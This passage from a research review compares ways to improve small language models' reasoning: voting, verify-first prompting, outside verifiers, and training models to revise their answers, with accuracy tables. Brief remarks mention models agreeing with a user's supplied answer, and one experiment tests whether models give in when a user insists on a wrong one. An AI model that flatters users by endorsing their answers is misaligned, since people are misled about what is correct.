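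*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting hurts small models on most hard science problems. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared always voting over five answers with an ideal rule that votes only when voting helps. In all 12 cases, the ideal rule was more accurate (1.09 to 1.74 times as accurate as always voting) and used 23% to 30% of the computation. This rule can't be used in practice because it requires knowing which answers are right, but its results show that the model's single most probable answer was right on many questions where the vote was wrong. A practical rule, which uses signals from the first answer, skipped 45% to 99% of the votes and saved 36% to 79% of the computation.

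Like a retry, voting also can't correct an error that the model makes every time.

### Giving the model a wrong answer to check first

Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, found a way to use an error without exemplars and with little extra computation. Their prompt gives the model an answer to the actual question, asks it to check that answer, and then asks it to solve the problem step by step. The supplied answer is a random option for multiple-choice questions and 1 for every mathematics problem, introduced with "I guess the answer is 1 but is possibly wrong". In the mathematics prompts, Wu and Yao also wrote the first words of the model's reply, "If the answer 1 is correct", so that it had to begin with the check.

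In the pencil problem from the first section, such a check might show that if 1 pencil is left after the teachers hand out 30, the school must have bought 31, but 4 boxes of 12 make 48. The check therefore mentions the 30 pencils before the model starts its own solution, where it might have left them out.

Wu and Yao tested instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used the two largest only on the GPQA science questions. The table gives the six small models' accuracy on mathematics, in percent. The ordinary prompt is an instruction to show step-by-step working.

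| Model | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, verify first | MATH-500, ordinary | MATH-500, verify first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6 | 60.1 | 23.0 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61.6 | 74.5 | 47.4 | 56.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.1 | 80.2 | 42.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79.0 | 87.2 | 59.8 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2 | 88.6 | 45.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 90.9 | 95.8 | 75.6 | 78.8 |

Every score rose, and the smallest models gained the most. On GPQA the gains were only 1 to 5 points, probably because checking a random option doesn't supply missing knowledge. Averaged over the models, replies were 46% longer on GSM8K and 37% longer on MATH-500. A vote generates far more text because it needs at least three attempts.

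The ordinary prompt may have been a weak baseline, though. Avsian and colleagues measured 83.9% for Qwen2.5 3B on GSM8K without exemplars. The developers' technical report gives 86.7%, which is almost the same as the verify-first score. The experiment also has no control in which the model writes a longer reply without checking anything.

#### Does checking first always help?

Wu and Yao offer a proof that checking a wrong answer can only help on average. They treat a problem as a set of conditions that the answer must meet, and assume that a model solving it directly overlooks some of them. Checking a wrong answer exposes a condition that the answer violates, and the model then meets any condition it has written down. This shrinks the set of answers the model might give while keeping the right answer in it.

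Small models don't always meet these assumptions. Wu and Yao found a fair number of problems that models solved with the ordinary prompt but got wrong when they checked a proposed answer first. This was more common in smaller models, such as those with 3 or 8 billion parameters. In a problem about three-egg omelets, the model correctly rejected the proposed answer of 1 but then counted the three eggs twice and answered 21 dozen eggs instead of 7. Checking may use up attention that a weak model needs to solve the problem.

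The benefit was similar whether the supplied answer was 1 or 2025, so it doesn't come from a lucky hint. Supplying the true answer, without saying it was true, raised accuracy considerably. Wu and Yao take this as evidence that verifying an answer is easier for models than producing one, although some models may also have agreed with the user.

#### Using the model's own answer

For programming and other tasks without a simple guess, Wu and Yao had the model answer once, then check that answer before solving the task again. This is revision, but the second prompt includes only the first answer, not the working. On HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B solved 81.1% of the tasks on its first attempt. It reached 90.2% with this method and 85.9% with ordinary self-correction, in which it also saw its earlier working.

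Wu and Yao included a demanding retry control, in which the model made two independent attempts and a task counted as solved if either was right. Llama scored 84.8% this way, solving nine fewer tasks than with the new method. On MBPP, another programming benchmark, the retry scored slightly higher than the new method, 62.6% to 61.5%. On one set of tasks that required calling outside software, a second independent attempt added only 1.5 points, which suggests that the two attempts were often nearly identical. More randomness might have made the retry harder to beat.

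Repeating the check over several rounds also beat voting on MATH-500 when only a few calls were available. Ordinary self-correction, which carried all the earlier working forward, got much worse with more rounds. A prompt writer could apply this to error-and-revision exemplars by showing the model only its first answer, without the faulty steps that led to it.

### Outside verifiers

A verifier judges whether an answer is right. It can be another model or a program, such as one that runs code against a set of tests. The simplest way to use one is to draw answers from the small model until the verifier accepts one. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, a the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If its judgments and the attempts are independent, the accepted answer is right with probability

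$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,f}$$

A verifier's value depends mostly on how many wrong answers it accepts. Suppose a small model is right 40% of the time and retries until the verifier accepts an answer. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones raises accuracy to 86%, after an average of 2.4 attempts. One that accepts every right answer and 89.5% of wrong ones, like the worst case in Kim's tests of Gemini as a checker, raises it only to 43%. On a two-option question that the model also gets right 40% of the time, a majority vote over five answers would lower accuracy to 32%.

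#### Deciding which answers to revise

A verifier can also decide which answers the small model should revise. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, tested this with two chat models, Llama 2 13B and Gemma 7B. They first trained each model to repair errors, using only text that the model had written itself:

1. The model answers each training question ten times, and a program marks the answers against the key.
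2. The model sees one of its wrong solutions beside one of its right solutions, and writes feedback on each step of the wrong one.
3. A program discards feedback that has the wrong format or doesn't end with the right answer. The model then tries to repair the wrong solution with the remaining feedback, and only feedback that leads to a right answer stays in the data.
4. The model trains on the question and the wrong solution alone, and learns to write feedback on the first faulty step followed by a corrected solution.

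Few critiques survived. Llama wrote 56,843 for GSM8K, of which 14,499 passed, and Gemma kept only 4,623 of 52,669.

The next table gives final accuracy in percent for two cases. Llama was trained and tested on CommonsenseQA. Gemma was trained on GSM8K and tested on 181 of the easiest MATH problems. The rows marked "prompted" show results from a method like Self-Refine instead of the new training.

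| What decides which answers to revise | How the model revises | Llama 2 13B, CommonsenseQA | Gemma 7B, easy MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | | 69.7 | 27.1 |
| The model, prompted | Prompted | 62.2 | 28.2 |
| The answer key | Prompted | 83.7 | 29.3 |
| The model, trained as a verifier | Trained | 69.7 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4 | Trained | 72.4 | 39.2 |
| The answer key | Trained | 86.2 | 44.2 |

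On GSM8K math problems, training raised Llama's repair rate from 4% to 14% and Gemma's from 2% to 17% when the answer key was used to select the answers to revise. It did not improve accuracy when the small model also had to decide which answers were wrong. On CommonsenseQA, guessing would have produced much of the gain seen with the answer key, since replacing each wrong answer with a random pick from the other four options would have raised Llama's accuracy to 77.3%.

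On GSM8K, GPT-4's verdicts raised Llama's accuracy from 37.2% to 41.4%, but GPT-4 itself gets over 90% of such problems right, so anyone who can call it for a verdict could ask it for the answer instead. A separate verifier makes most sense where it doesn't have to solve the problem, as when a program runs tests on code or checks whether a proposed schedule breaks any rules.

### Training a model to revise without a verifier

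Han, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Model Can Self-Correct*, tried to fit the whole self-correction process into a single reply. They trained six models with 6 to 13 billion parameters on about 15,000 multiple-choice examples. To build the examples, a program collected a model's answers and marked them. The training text follows each right answer with a statement that it is correct, and each wrong answer with an admission of error, a new explanation written by GPT-3.5 and the right answer.

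To keep the models from learning to write wrong answers, Han and colleagues left those answers' tokens out of the training objective, a step called masking. CuteGPT 7B judged 2% of its answers on OpenBookQA, a science test, to be right when trained without masking, and 71% when trained with it. They attributed the difference to the training data, which had more wrong first answers than right ones. The wrong answer in a prompt's exemplar can't be masked this way, so the model processes it like the rest of the text.

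On OpenBookQA, revision raised ChatGLM 6B from 37.0% to 42.6% and CuteGPT 7B from 25.2% to 29.0%. Llama 2 7B and the two Vicuna models gained at most 0.4 points because they almost never changed an answer. But ChatGLM corrected only 19% of its wrong answers and changed 17% of its right ones to wrong ones, so it gained mainly because it started with so few right answers. CuteGPT's first answers were no more accurate than guessing among the four options, and exactly a third of the wrong answers it changed became right, the rate expected if it had picked at random from the other three.

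#### Why imitating corrections isn't enough

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* compares several ways of training Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial model of undisclosed size, on MATH problems. The simplest trains the model on its own transcripts in which a second answer corrected a wrong first one. These transcripts are like the exemplars in a prompt where every exemplar shows a correction, but there are far more of them. The repair and break rates in the table are calculated from the published figures.

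| Method | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Self-Refine prompts, no training | 52.8% | 51.8% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| Imitating successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| The same, with kept right answers added | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Imitating pairs of wrong and right solutions | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
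| Reinforcement learning (SCoRe) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Training the model to imitate only corrections left the break rate as high as before. Adding transcripts in which the model kept a right answer cut the break rate but also halved the repair rate, so the second answer was hardly better than the first. The researchers identify two causes. The training data contains the original model's wrong answers, but the trained model makes different ones. Imitation also tends to teach a model to write its best first answer and then leave it unchanged.

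The last row is their own method, SCoRe, which lets the model practise on its own current mistakes in two stages. In the first, it earns a reward for a right second answer, with a penalty if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. This stops it from simply improving the first answer and copying it. In the second stage both answers earn rewards, and the second also gets a bonus:

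$$\text{bonus} = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. With α set to 2, correcting a wrong answer adds 2 to the reward, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 2, and keeping an answer adds nothing.

Part of SCoRe's advantage comes from a poor starting point. The revision prompt begins "There might be an error in the solution above", which probably encouraged the untrained model to change right answers. Reinforcement learning on single answers reached 61.8% with one call. Learning to revise added 2.6 points, or 13 of the 500 test problems, but required a second call. At larger budgets, the trained model did better by combining voting with revision than by voting alone. A vote over 32 separate solutions scored 7.4 points higher than a single solution, while a vote over 16 solutions and their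 16 revisions scored 10.5 points higher.

#### Smaller models and smaller datasets

*Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* applies a similar idea to Qwen2.5 1.5B and Phi-3-mini, which has just under 4 billion parameters. The models were trained on 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions benchmark and tested on another 500. In each round of training, the model answers the questions, revises its answers with two exemplars in the prompt, and trains on the revisions that turned a wrong answer into a right one. The next round starts with the newly trained model.

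In one set-up, Qwen wrote one answer and one revision for each training question, and none of the revisions improved on the original answer. The training had no improved revisions to use until the researchers drew more samples. This is one of the few direct observations of a small model prompted with examples of revision, and it suggests that two examples gave Qwen very little ability to correct factual errors.

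Training raised accuracy, but mostly by improving the first answers. In the best version, Phi-3-mini's first answers rose from 29.4% to 39.2%, and its revised answers reached 39.4%. In Qwen's best results, the first answers reached 30.0% and the revised ones only 24.8%. These are the highest test scores from any round, so they are somewhat optimistic. The improvement in first answers is surprising because the training used only the revisions. The researchers suggest that the model had learned some facts or become better at reasoning. It would be simpler for a user to take the trained model's first answer and skip the revision.

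Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat*, used even less data. They refined solutions to 700 basic arithmetic problems in repeated rounds, with some help from larger models. They trained the small model to imitate good solutions and to prefer better solutions to worse ones. Qwen2.5 7B's score rose from 83.1% to 88.6% on GSM8K and from 40.7% to 53.3% on a task that involves joining the last letters of words. On AIME 2025, with ten attempts per problem, it rose from 20% to 30%, a gain of three problems. It is unclear whether the GSM8K gain would help someone who already has an instruction-tuned model, since Avsian and colleagues measured 90.2% for that version of Qwen2.5 7B with no exemplars and no further training.

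Training on dialogues that show revision may not be the best way to change how a model behaves under pressure. In a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, the author trained copies of Phi-3-mini on equal amounts of different data and tested whether they stayed consistent when a user rephrased a question or insisted on a wrong answer. On a scale from 0 to 4, the original model scored 1.23, a copy trained on dialogues with checks and revisions scored 1.63, and a copy trained on data that gives it a fixed persona scored 1.89. The test was small and the author used GPT-5 to help with the scoring, so the order of the two trained copies could easily change.

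### Why might a few exemplars not be enough?

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied when a model has to see corrections to learn from them. They trained models from scratch on computer-generated word problems, which let them control every mistake in the data. The problems describe quantities that depend on one another, and the usual error is to start calculating a quantity before its inputs are known. In the data with mistakes, some solution steps begin with a quantity that can't be calculated yet, followed by a marker that means "go back" and then the right step.

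A model that had seen only correct solutions scored 78% on one set of problems that were harder than any in training. A model that saw mistakes and corrections from the start scored 95%, even though it trained on the same amount of text and so saw fewer problems. The gain was largest when about half of the steps had a mistake inserted. The model still made few mistakes of its own, and masking the wrong steps made little difference.

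The result was much weaker when the model saw corrections only after its original training. Ye and colleagues took a model trained only on correct solutions and trained it further on mistakes and corrections using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The best score from this approach was 83%, according to the slides for *Physics of Language Models*, and some versions scored as low as 65%. Training all the weights worked, but it took as much data as the original training.

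With a little extra training, the first model's internal state showed with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. Ye and colleagues used this signal to send the model back to the previous step whenever it seemed to have made a mistake, but its score rose only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector would have added about 7 points. They conclude that correcting errors is a separate skill from detecting them, and that a model can't easily learn to correct errors after pretraining.

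Exemplars don't change a model's weights, so on this evidence a handful of them would be unlikely to teach it to correct itself. But the models in this study were trained without any examples of correction, while ordinary pretraining data contains at least some. OLMo-2 could already recover from some planted errors after pretraining, so in a model like it, exemplars would only need to bring out an existing ability.

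The training studies give mixed support to the idea that correction needs large changes to the weights. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues used LoRA and still raised the repair rates of Llama and Gemma severalfold. In the study by Han and colleagues, the three models trained with LoRA hardly revised their answers. ChatGLM gained the most, though its training left the original weights unchanged and adjusted only a set of numbers that act like an extra prompt. An optimised prompt can therefore make a small model revise more often, but ChatGLM's similar repair and break rates suggest that it didn't learn much about which answers to change.

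If exemplars do work this way, they should help most in models that have had a lot of practice at correction. But in the only evidence on this, exemplars that probably included corrections made the reasoning models in *From Harm to Help* less accurate.
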